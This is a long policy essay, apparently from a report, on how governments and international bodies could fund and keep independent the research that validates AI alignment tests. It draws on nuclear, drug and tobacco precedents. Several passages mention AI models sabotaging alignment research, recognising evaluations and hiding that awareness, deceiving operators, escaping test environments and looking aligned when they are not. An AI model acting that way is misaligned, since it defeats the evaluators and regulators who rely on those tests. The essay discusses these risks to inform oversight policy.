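A regulator that has relied on a test for years may be reluctant to fund research that could show the test is bad. Suppose its officials have cleared 50 models with a detector, and a researcher asks for money to find out whether the detector misses half of all flaws. If the study found that it does, all 50 decisions would be in doubt. The NRC faced a milder version of this problem in 1988, when it let companies keep a faulty cooling formula in models it had already approved. A science agency with no role in approvals would find it easier to fund such a study.

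Most national safety institutes have no approvals to defend, so they already have some of this freedom. But they build tests and have preferences about research. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that many of its alignment questions concerned scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI work they can't fully check themselves. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge. The institute said this emphasis largely reflected what its own teams and collaborators had been working on, and told applicants not to treat it as a ranking. It was commendably open about this, but a funder's interests can influence the agenda without anyone acting in bad faith.

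Separation also has a drawback. The FDA's university centers did competent research, but its drug and device reviewers had too little say in what they studied. A better arrangement would divide the work. The people who test models or write the rules would draw up the questions, outside scientists would choose between proposals, and a team that had no part in building a test would run its blind trial. The Alignment Project comes close to having outside scientists choose, since expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

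### Is public research too slow?

AISI announced the Alignment Project's grants just under seven months after launching the project, which is quick for a government. But a two-year study that began in early 2026 would still not finish until 2028. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, shelved GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 in less than three months. Research on any one of these models could be out of date before publication.

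Automation makes the objection stronger. The AI agent in AuditBench carried out 896 investigations with each set of tools, which five researchers in Tübingen could not do by hand. If agents also learn to invent and refine methods by themselves, developers might complete years of alignment research in the time a public funder takes to review applications. On this view, governments should leave the research to developers and spend their money on something else.

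An AI used for alignment research may be the same kind of model whose alignment is in doubt. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the Alignment Project expects AI to play a large part in aligning future AI and treats the ways this could go wrong as a priority. One risk is that an AI research assistant sabotages the work. Souly and colleagues looked for such sabotage and found none, but their method could have missed it.

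Faster research also makes independent checking more necessary. Suppose agents produce 100 new detectors, each of which really catches only 68% of flaws, and their developer tries them all on 20 planted flaws. Any one detector has a 2.5% chance of catching at least 18. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

The developer could then publish the lucky detector with an apparent success rate of 90%, without having cheated. Testing the detector again on flaws that neither the developer nor its agents have seen would expose the inflated rate, and these unseen flaws become more valuable as the developer and its agents can produce more detectors.

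Institutes should probably build and guard the planted-fault models and run the blind trials, rather than try to invent detectors faster than developers do. They should probably also use AI agents for whatever parts of the work they can check. The Alignment Project already offers its grantees credits for cloud computing and commercial models.

People who worry about slow regulation also have a reason to support this work, because an agency can finish a review in a few days only if somebody has already validated its tests. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned after the CAISI agreements that reviews before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, wanted reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". As Carvao argues, reviews need clear standards and time limits.

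### Could the research make AI more capable?

Some alignment research could also help developers build more powerful models. Silverstein and Ganguli's Stanford project, part of the Alignment Project's portfolio, studies a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. They hope to make the outcome of training easier to predict and steer. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, any developer could use the change to train a stronger model for the same money.

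In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists presents faster adoption as a benefit of interpretability. It wants the US to be able to deploy advanced AI sooner in military, intelligence and other high-stakes work. Someone who thinks capabilities are already advancing too fast could read the memo as an argument against the funding.

Measurement research carries less of this risk, but still some. Casper and colleagues point out that benchmarks guide research on capabilities, because developers work to raise their scores. Findings about evaluation awareness could also be misused. A developer that learned which clues reveal a test could train its model to stop mentioning them, and the model would then look unaware of the test while still recognizing it. The Tübingen researchers plan to publish their results openly, so this possibility deserves attention before they release everything.

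Nobody knows how large these effects are. Private companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI when Watney testified, so a £27 million fund adds very little to the total. But a single good idea about training could spread to every developer. A funder can reduce the risk by asking whether the result of each proposal would be more useful for judging models or for building them. By that standard, a collection of models with planted faults is easier to justify than a new optimizer.

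### Research as a reason for delay

A government that funds research can put off any proposed rule by saying that the results are not in yet. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped the company play down the dangers of smoking. After he broke with the company, he called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

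A country can lead in funding while requiring little of developers, as the UK does. Casper and colleagues listed 15 policies that would help governments gather evidence, and checked which ones seven jurisdictions had adopted by February 2025. The EU had adopted nine in full and five in part. The UK had adopted one, by setting up an AI institute. It did not require developers to register their models, report serious incidents or describe how they would shut a model down. The UK launched its Alignment Project fund five months later, so the fund can't have caused this lack of requirements, but ministers could cite it as a reason not to add them.

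Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

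Researchers can't find out whether a test predicts misconduct after release unless developers report what happened, and they can't study accidental flaws unless developers disclose them. If a government waited for the research before requiring these reports and disclosures, researchers would lack the data they need.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing on the downsides of their proposals. They describe unnecessary registration as a practically negligible burden, which is reasonable for a form that a few large companies fill in. But their list also includes independent assessments, which can mislead people if the tests are bad. Requirements to keep records and report incidents are easier to defend now, because they are useful even if every current alignment test is worthless.

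People who want more evidence before regulation also have a serious argument. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he insisted that policy rest on empirical evidence and science. A rule that blocks models based on a bad test could keep a sound model off the market and let through one whose developer had learned to pass it. About half the alarms from the last section's hypothetical detector were false, even though the detector was fairly good. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 people who made a similar argument in a 2024 article had industry ties that the article did not list. Those ties are worth knowing about, but they don't make the argument wrong.

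Using a lack of observed disasters as evidence of safety takes the argument too far. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986. By the calculation for runs without failures, nine successes give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 28%.

Nuclear regulators showed that a government can regulate and do research at the same time. The research on emergency cooling took far too long, but the pessimistic rule of 1974 protected the public in the meantime. A government that funds alignment research could likewise set interim limits while the research continues. It could also fix a date to review them and state in advance what will happen if the research fails to produce a usable test.

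### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Some of these disputes are about facts that governments could investigate. They could require companies to report their spending on shared tests, to find out whether companies neglect them. They could record how long a public grant takes to produce a test that evaluators use, and whether the test still works on the models then on sale. It would be much harder to measure how far alignment research speeds up capabilities, but that is also a factual question, and evidence could in principle change people's minds about it.

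Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two officials might both accept the figures for the hypothetical detector: the best estimate is that 0.55% of the models it clears are flawed, and the pessimistic estimate is 1.7%. One might approve a cleared model because at least 98% of such models are sound, while the other might refuse because a flaw in a model with millions of users could do enormous harm. Better research might narrow the gap between 0.55% and 1.7%, but the officials would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

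Their underlying disagreement is about who should bear the consequences of not knowing whether a model is safe. If a regulator approves models until someone proves them dangerous, the public bears the risk, including people who never chose to use the product. Hugging Face, for example, had its systems attacked during another company's evaluation. If the regulator refuses models until someone proves them safe, developers lose sales and customers lose a useful tool, perhaps one that would have found a treatment or prevented an accident. Legislators have to choose between these defaults even if they fund all the research anyone has asked for. If they don't set a default in law, developers can keep releasing models while the evidence is missing, and the public bears the risk.

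## Should an international AI body fund it too?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to block the release of any model that often deceives its operators. Each government would want evidence about the other's models, but neither would readily accept a test that the other had designed, paid for and run. Each would suspect that the other's researchers had built the test to miss faults in their own country's models. Even excellent research can leave this problem unsolved if a national safety institute funds it.

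An international body could fund the research jointly, but nobody has set one up to do this for AI alignment. Whether to set one up depends on what joint funding would buy that national funding can't, and on what it might give away.

### What joint funding would add

The best argument for international funding is trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries are more likely to trust and use a method for verifying claims about AI if they developed it together. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. The same reasoning applies to an alignment test, because scientists who have helped choose the scenarios and have read the scoring code know where a trick could be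 hidden.

Sharing costs is a weaker argument, at least for small projects. By the last section's estimate, a blind trial on 200 models would take investigators about 9,600 hours. If the ten members of the international measurement network split the work equally, each would contribute 960 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. But any rich country could pay for the whole trial alone. The argument is stronger for computing power, because planting flaws in very large models takes more of it than most universities have. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could build a shared research cluster for such work.

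Joint funding could also pay for replication. The safety institutes showed the need for this when they got conflicting scores on a simple mathematics test. A fund with several members could require a second country to repeat every important trial before anyone relied on the results.

Finally, most countries will use frontier models but have no company that makes them. Kenya belongs to the measurement network, but Kenyan officials have little say in what an American developer or a British institute chooses to test. A model that is honest in English might mislead people in Swahili, and researchers in Nairobi have more reason to look for that than researchers in London. Votes in a joint fund would let such countries add their own questions to the fund's research agenda.

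### Slow decisions and national shares

International bodies often need all their members to agree. If each of ten members had an independent 95% chance of approving a new test, the chance that all ten approved it would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 29 members, the number of governments that back the International AI Safety Report, it would be about 23%. The 95% figure is invented, but the example shows why a body that needs unanimity would struggle to keep up with models that developers replace within months. Majority voting would be faster, though a country that lost an important vote might stop funding the body.

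Governments also like to see the money they contribute spent at home. If all 42 countries with applicants to the UK's Alignment Project had paid into it, at least 34 would have received no grants, because the winners work in only eight countries. An international fund could avoid complaints by giving every member a share of the grants, but then it would have to turn down better projects elsewhere.

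Big shared facilities also tend to run late. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, is nine years behind schedule.

### Helping a rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which research with a rival could backfire:

1. It could make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques also improve performance.
2. It could help the rival catch up, for example by giving its researchers better computers or better ways of getting results out of a model.
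3. It could reveal other secrets. Researchers can't estimate how much damage an AI could do to a power grid without knowing the grid's weaknesses.
4. It could create an opening for sabotage, such as a hidden flaw in software that both sides use.

They judge that joint work on verification methods and written protocols carries less of this risk than joint work on infrastructure or evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, but evaluations may require techniques for getting the best possible performance from a model, which a rival can use to improve its own models.

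Bucknall and colleagues rank evaluations as a single category, but much of the danger comes from capability evaluations. Knowing how to make a model better at hacking is much more useful to an attacker than knowing how to measure whether a coding model lies about its work. They accept that the risk varies, and they see little danger in tests for false or biased content or in research on the general theory of evaluation. Much of the propensity research that regulators need is also of the safer kind.

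Mistrust may prevent cooperation even where the technical risk is low. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless. An American official who believed the accusation would be reluctant to give Chinese researchers unusual access to those models, even to test whether the models are honest.

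### The main proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" modeled on ITER and on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The project would have its own engineers, substantial computing power, and access to models through agreements with developers. Its researchers would study how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues expect the US and UK governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project, with more members joining later.

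Ho and colleagues warn that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can best see how models are built, though joint appointments would help. Its staff might also copy a model or learn how to reproduce it, so the project might have to restrict its membership and what each researcher can see. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that developers might do less safety research of their own if an international project was doing it for them. Ho and colleagues leave open whether such a project would be the most effective way to make progress.

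The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, produced a different proposal in Venice in September 2024. The meeting's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urges states to support independent research on verification, and the meeting called for global safety and verification funds to pay for it. Verification here means giving one state good grounds to believe another's claims about its AI. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an organizer's account of the meeting, the scientists also wanted national authorities to demand a high-confidence safety case before a developer deploys a model above certain capability thresholds. Verification matters for these safety cases too, because a foreign government would have little reason to believe one it couldn't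 check.

The Singapore Consensus lists research priorities but provides no funding. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which followed a conference in April 2025. A second conference in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with participants from 13 countries. Its contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes.

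The document reports agreement on several points that matter to a regulator: the science of evaluating propensities is "not fully mature", models' awareness of being tested has already undermined some tests, and current tests can't rule out a given harmful behavior. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model recognizes them and secure facilities where outsiders can examine models. It describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", so it isn't binding. But an international fund could adopt much of it as its first call for proposals, which would avoid a year or two of argument about what to study.

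### A CERN for AI

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" involve far more money. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wants the European Union to build a laboratory whose core mission would be the scientific problem of trustworthy AI. In 2024 the think tank, then called ICFG, proposed a budget of about €35 billion, roughly a thousand times the size of the Alignment Project. The laboratory would have one central site for researchers and up to five for computers. CFG would accept private money after careful screening and admit "like-minded" countries from outside the EU.

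The laboratory would also have a commercial purpose. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* presents it as a remedy for Europe's weakness in technology, and one of the think tank's researchers called the project perhaps the EU's last chance to catch up with foreign developers. That purpose may be a good reason to build the laboratory, but it would make the laboratory a poor judge of other developers' models. American and Chinese developers would have to trust tests from an institution trying to compete with them. A laboratory open only to like-minded countries also couldn't produce a test that rivals had built together.

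CERN itself had an easier task. No company was selling what it studied, so its members could publish their findings without ruining anyone's business. Chatham House describes how scientists such as Niels Bohr lobbied European governments for a physics laboratory after the Second World War, and CERN opened in 1954. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* attributes much of CERN's success to its binding treaty, and finds the Commission's AI initiatives far weaker.

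Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, likes the idea, but in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* he writes that the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that suits the interests of companies and countries. He also wants someone to work out how skeptical outsiders could verify that an AI system is safe without endangering its security. PYMNTS reports that three researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada have attempted a design for a joint laboratory, which assumes that countries have already decided to cooperate closely on AI.

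*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a more basic objection. It argues that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. It says governments should therefore agree on red lines in a treaty, then create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

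The essay is right that a laboratory can't substitute for rules, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus also concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Still, an inspection body needs something to measure. Nuclear inspectors could weigh uranium from the start, but an inspector enforcing a red line against deceptive models would have no accepted way to tell whether a model had crossed it. The treaty would therefore need the research as well.

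### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was due to meet by November. Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share ways of testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

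Bessent emphasized afterwards that the two presidents had agreed a human must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. At the summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in the same city, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Neither government appears to have committed money to joint research.

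Few experts had expected it to. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several predicted an incident-reporting system but no technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow.

Even so, the dialogue could help researchers. Exchanging testing practices is the kind of work on protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe. Incident reports would show which faults arise in real models, and researchers could then plant similar faults. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

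The two governments also worry about some of the same faults. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* describes new Chinese guidance that warns of models deceiving evaluators and escaping from test environments. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it would give Chinese scientists an official reason to work on evaluation awareness with foreigners.

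Scientists can work together across borders before their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues cite research showing that American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. A fund that paid universities could build on these collaborations, but it would have to comply with both countries' export controls and rules on foreign research.

### Detecting nuclear tests

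States have paid before for research on how to check one another. In the late 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and underground tests were the hardest to detect. A small explosion shakes the ground much like a small earthquake, so a country might cheat and claim the shaking was an earthquake.

The US Defense Department responded with Vela Uniform, a large seismology research program. It paid universities to study how waves travel through the earth, and it helped set up more than 100 standard seismograph stations in about 60 countries. Scientists anywhere could use the records. They found that the long, slow waves that travel along the surface are usually weaker after an explosion than after an earthquake with an equally strong first jolt. Comparing the surface waves with the first jolt became one of the main ways to tell explosions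 from earthquakes.

The measurements were public, so a Soviet seismologist could check the physics without trusting the Pentagon, which controlled the money. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War. The group did not distribute a large research budget. Countries paid for their own stations and scientists, and the group designed a common system for exchanging data and tested it in three large exercises between 1984 and the mid-1990s.

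That work became the basis of the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. In 2006 the unfinished network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, although the explosion was very small. The research greatly improved states' ability to verify a ban, but it took more than three decades. The treaty still hasn't come into force because some of the countries that must ratify it have refused, even though better detection removed an excuse for rejecting a ban.

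AI researchers have a harder problem in one respect than seismologists who distinguish earthquakes from bombs. An AI system might try to look aligned when it isn't, and the signs of misalignment may change as new systems are built, whereas the physics that separates earthquakes from bombs stays the same.

### Nuclear inspections and a shared reactor

The IAEA has a small budget for developing new inspection methods, so it relies on support programs run by about twenty of its member states and the European Commission. The United States started the first program in 1977. The agency publishes a list of what its inspectors need, each government chooses which items to pay for, and national laboratories usually do the work. The agency then decides whether inspectors may use the result.

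This arrangement helped inspectors find signs of undeclared nuclear work. Earlier inspections had mostly checked whether declared material was missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons program alongside its declared nuclear sites. The agency and member states' laboratories then developed environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory checks it for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. In 2003, such samples revealed particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran that didn't match its declarations.

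A weakness is that governments can ignore items on the list that don't interest them or that might expose an ally. But the inspectors still decide what to ask for and what to accept, the two decisions that matter most to them. The FDA's university centers lacked a division of labor like this.

The precedent from reactor safety is the LOFT reactor in Idaho, where the NRC had staged cooling accidents. When the NRC finished its own program in the early 1980s, the United States and about nine other countries kept the reactor running as a joint project under the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They shared the cost of eight more experiments. A board of the paying countries oversaw the program, and an American contractor ran the reactor. In the last experiment, in 1985, the contractor deliberately let the fuel overheat until it was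 badly damaged.

Few countries would have built such a reactor just to deliberately destroy its fuel. By sharing one, several national regulators got measurements to check their own computer programs, while still judging their own reactors independently. The members were all friendly market economies, though, so the project is good evidence for sharing an expensive facility among allies but provides little evidence about sharing one with a rival.

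### What researchers could share

How much an international body could do for AI depends on what access to models the research needs. Ho and colleagues point out that evaluators can develop many tests through an API, which lets them send a model prompts and receive its answers without seeing inside it. Interpretability research needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. But Ho and colleagues add that interpretability researchers may not need the newest models.

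That concession has become more valuable since 2023. The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Scientists from rival countries could therefore do much realistic research together without revealing secrets.

| Research | What it needs | What rivals could share |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics for rare failures, scoring rules, control scenarios | Any model, or none | Everything |
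| Interpretability tools and trials with planted flaws on open-weight models | Downloadable weights | Everything, once the blind trial is over |
| Propensity tests of commercial models | Prompts and answers through an API | Methods and results, but not scenarios still in use |
| Disguising a test so that models don't recognize it | Records of real use and details of the test system | General findings, but not the disguise itself |
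| Interpretability on the newest guarded models | Weights, inside a secure facility | Results and error rates |
| A model's tendency to attack computers or help with weapons | Expert prompting and sensitive systems | Very little, except between close allies |

The guarded models still matter because a detector that works on one model may fail on another, as AISI's deception probes showed. Somebody would have to repeat each trial on the models that regulators judge.

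The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes a "double-blind" facility for testing models, in which the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the tests. It considers such facilities possible, but engineers still have to build efficient ones. A foreign government would also need proof that the model in the facility was the one on sale. Bucknall and colleagues list methods for proving such claims as a promising subject for joint research, but warn that a partner might hide a back door in the method and use it to cheat. They suggest developing such methods in public and paying people who find faults.

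### A trial that neither side has to trust

Open-weight models would allow two rivals to check a detector together at little risk. Nobody has announced such a trial, but it could work like this:

1. Both governments agree on an open-weight model, a detector and a scoring rule.
2. Each government's researchers plant different flaws in 50 copies of the model and prepare 50 sound copies.
3. Each side publishes a digital fingerprint of its answer key. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the key but would no longer match if anyone altered it.
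4. They exchange the models and run the detector on computers with no connection to anything else, in case the other side has hidden something harmful.
5. They publish their verdicts, then the answer keys.

Suppose the detector catches 45 of the 50 flaws that the American team planted and 30 of the 50 that the Chinese team planted. A trial using only the American team's flaws would have put its detection rate at 90%, but the joint rate is 75%. The gap shows that the rate depends heavily on who planted the flaws. Both governments would know how far to trust the detector without having learned anything about each other's guarded models.

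One side could still cheat by planting flaws that were too easy, hoping its rival would rely on a bad test. As protection, each government would have its own 50 flaws and could discount results from the other half.

### Laboratory, fund or coordinator

An international body could employ the researchers itself, give grants to others, or organize work that national governments pay for.

| | Central laboratory | Grant fund | Coordinator |
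|---|---|---|---|
| What the money buys | Staff, computers and buildings | Projects at universities and nonprofits | A small office and common protocols |
| Who controls the research | The director and member states | A selection panel | Each government, for its own part |
| Access to guarded models | One agreement with each developer, and a large target for spies | Hard for each grantee to arrange | National institutes use the access they already have |
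| Time to first results | Probably years | A year or two | Months, for work already under way |
| Likeliest failure | Obsolete or captured by its members' industrial aims | Grants spread by nationality | Nobody pays for the dull but necessary work |

A central laboratory makes sense when the work needs equipment that no member can afford alone, as with CERN's accelerators. Alignment research may reach that point if planting flaws in frontier-sized models becomes very expensive. But a laboratory with Chinese members would now face severe obstacles. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on November 16, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese organizations rent in other countries. A shared cluster like the one Bucknall and colleagues imagine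 would probably need an exemption from those limits.

The network of safety institutes is already a rough version of an international coordinator. When it first met in 2024, NIST reported more than $11 million in funding for research on synthetic content, meaning images, sound and text made by AI. This shows that countries can fund work on common problems without a treaty. However, the network has since concentrated on joint testing, and China isn't a member.

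A grant fund falls between the two. It could start quickly, as the Alignment Project did with several governments' money, and it could pay Chinese and American scientists to work on the same project. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) makes a related argument about AI misuse in cyberspace, finding that public-interest research there is currently underfunded.

The precedents favor starting with the coordinator and giving it a modest fund. Most of the research can stay with national institutes and universities, as it did with the seismologists and the nuclear inspectors' laboratories. The common fund would pay for collections of planted-fault models from several countries, repeat trials abroad, and tests in languages that developers neglect, since no single country has much reason to provide these. If ten members each put in £1 million a year, they could support ten to twenty projects the size of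 the Alignment Project's average grant, without any member having to reveal a model's weights.

The fund should choose projects on merit and guarantee poorer members a say in choosing the research questions instead of a share of the grants. It should also let a few countries go ahead without the rest. If governments later create an international body to license frontier models, that body could take over the list of questions and decide which tests to accept, as the IAEA does, while others continue the research.

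## How can the research be kept independent of developers?

No matter who funds research on alignment tests, developers will own the models being studied and employ many of the people who understand them. They may also provide some of the funding. They can therefore influence the research in five ways: through money, access to models and computing power, the choice of questions, the movement of staff, and control over publication. Each can bias the results even if nobody falsifies anything.

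### Influence without fraud

A funder influences research mostly by choosing which laboratories to support. Suppose a developer gives grants to ten laboratories and renews the five whose results it finds most useful. All ten may be honest, but after a few rounds the field will contain more laboratories whose methods happen to suit the developer.

Access gives a developer more direct control, because the developer can decide which version of a model researchers test and which records they read. If a model misbehaves in 1 run in 1,000, a team that sees 300 transcripts has a 74% chance of finding no misbehavior, and can truthfully report that it found none. With 3,000 transcripts, the chance falls to 5%. Researchers who depend on the developer for access also have a reason not to annoy it.

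A developer can influence which questions researchers study without changing their findings. If it pays for ten studies of whether models flatter users and none of whether they hide their mistakes, the public will get ten accurate papers on flattery and no evidence from that funding about hidden mistakes.

Staff who move between developers and evaluators bring useful knowledge, but an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer may judge it too leniently, and one who has just left a developer may share its assumptions about which risks are real. In 2016, Bien and Prasad traced the careers of FDA staff who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood disorders, and found that 15 of the 26 who left the agency later worked or consulted for drug companies. This shows how common the move is, but not whether it changed any decisions.

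If developers control publication, the published reports can misrepresent the whole field even if each one is accurate. Suppose evaluators examine ten developers and three deserve a bad report. If two of those three withdraw before publication, the public sees one bad report out of eight, or 12.5%, when the true share is 30%.

### The evidence from medicine

Medicine has the best evidence on how much sponsorship matters. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues published a systematic review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, for Cochrane, an organization that combines the results of medical studies. They found 75 papers that compared drug and device studies funded by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways.

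Manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies reported that the product worked, about 64% of the manufacturers' studies would.

Careless research doesn't explain the gap, because the manufacturers' studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But the conclusions of the manufacturers' studies matched their results less often. Companies may also mainly fund trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would produce a gap without any bias.

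Head-to-head drug trials help to separate these explanations. In 2006 Heres and colleagues reviewed company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of them. The drugs can't all be better than each other. A company can get such a result honestly by giving the rival drug at an unsuitable dose or by emphasizing side effects its own drug avoids.

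Selective publication can also badly distort the evidence. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared the journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the trial results that companies had submitted to the FDA. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. Turner and colleagues could discover this only because the law required companies to give the FDA their full results.

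Nobody appears to have done a comparable review for AI evaluations, where the size of the effect may differ. It could be larger, because AI evaluators have more freedom than drug researchers to adjust a test after seeing how a model responds. But developers sometimes publish results that embarrass them, as OpenAI did when it reported how little GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought revealed.

### Industry money with limits on industry control

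Regulators and scientists have tried several ways to use an industry's money or data without letting it control the research:

| | Who pays | Who chooses the work | Who interprets and publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments the NRC shares with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) | The NRC and the electricity industry | Both, by agreement | The NRC, for its own conclusions |
| The NRC's forward-looking research | Mostly nuclear companies, through fees | The NRC | The NRC |
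| Health Effects Institute | The US government and carmakers, about half each | A committee of scientists | The institute |
| Federal tobacco research | Tobacco companies, through a compulsory fee | The FDA sets priorities and scientists score proposals | The researchers |
| Drug user fees | Drug companies | The FDA, with goals it negotiates with the industry | The FDA |

West and colleagues explain that the NRC's memorandum of understanding with EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, lets the NRC interpret shared data for itself, so both sides can use one expensive experiment and still disagree about what it means. But if the partners never test the pipe break that worries the NRC most, interpreting the data independently won't make up for the missing test.

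A panel of 17 experts, including electricity company executives, a senior EPRI official, congressional staff and critics of the industry, raised this problem in 2001. The NRC's *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research* presents the members' separate views without seeking a consensus. According to the report, the NRC didn't have to run all the research it used, but it had to help plan that research and set its objectives. Independence could also make the research worse. Some members worried that, to stay independent, the NRC had been relying on obsolete or inadequate government laboratories.

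The panel's sharpest dispute was about fees. The NRC had to recover almost all its budget from the companies it licensed, including the cost of research on problems that might not arise for years. Several members wanted taxpayers to pay for that research, and some wanted them to pay for the whole research office. Members from the industry had an interest in this, but their argument has some merit, because a company that runs an old reactor gains little from research on designs that a competitor may build later. Tax funding is also risky, because Congress can cut it in any year. But fees had not protected the office's funding either, which the panel generally agreed was dangerously low.

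The Health Effects Institute has had to be more independent because its sponsors often opposed each other. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and carmakers set it up in 1980 to study the effects of vehicle exhaust, when neither trusted the other's research. One committee of scientists chooses the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results and publishes a commentary with each report. Sponsors cannot veto a study or stop its publication.

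The institute's hardest test came after Harvard researchers reported in 1993 that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted. Industry groups demanded the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. The institute arranged for an outside team to examine the data privately, and in 2000 that team confirmed the main result. The institute published this finding even though carmakers provided half its money and most of them would have preferred the result overturned.

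The check came too late to inform the EPA's limit on fine particles, which the agency set in 1997. It also didn't satisfy every critic. In 2018 the EPA proposed restricting its use of studies whose data were not public, which could have excluded the Harvard study even though it had passed the check.

Tobacco companies have less influence over the research they pay for. A 2009 law made them fund the FDA's tobacco regulation and set the yearly total in advance, at amounts that rose to $712 million from 2019. Each company's payment depends on its share of the market, so the FDA doesn't lose money if people smoke less. The FDA passes some of the money to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, whose outside reviewers score proposals from universities. In 2013 the two agencies funded 14 university centers this way.

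Critics have found faults in this system that the companies didn't cause. Congress left e-cigarettes out of the fee, so their makers didn't have to pay for research on them. In 2022 an outside review by the Reagan-Udall Foundation found that the FDA's tobacco center mostly reacted to events and lacked a clear strategy. Fifteen past presidents of a leading society for nicotine research argued in 2021 that the debate over e-cigarettes had emphasized the risks to teenagers and neglected the benefits to adult smokers who switch. If they were right, a public agency could choose unbalanced research questions even without industry influence.

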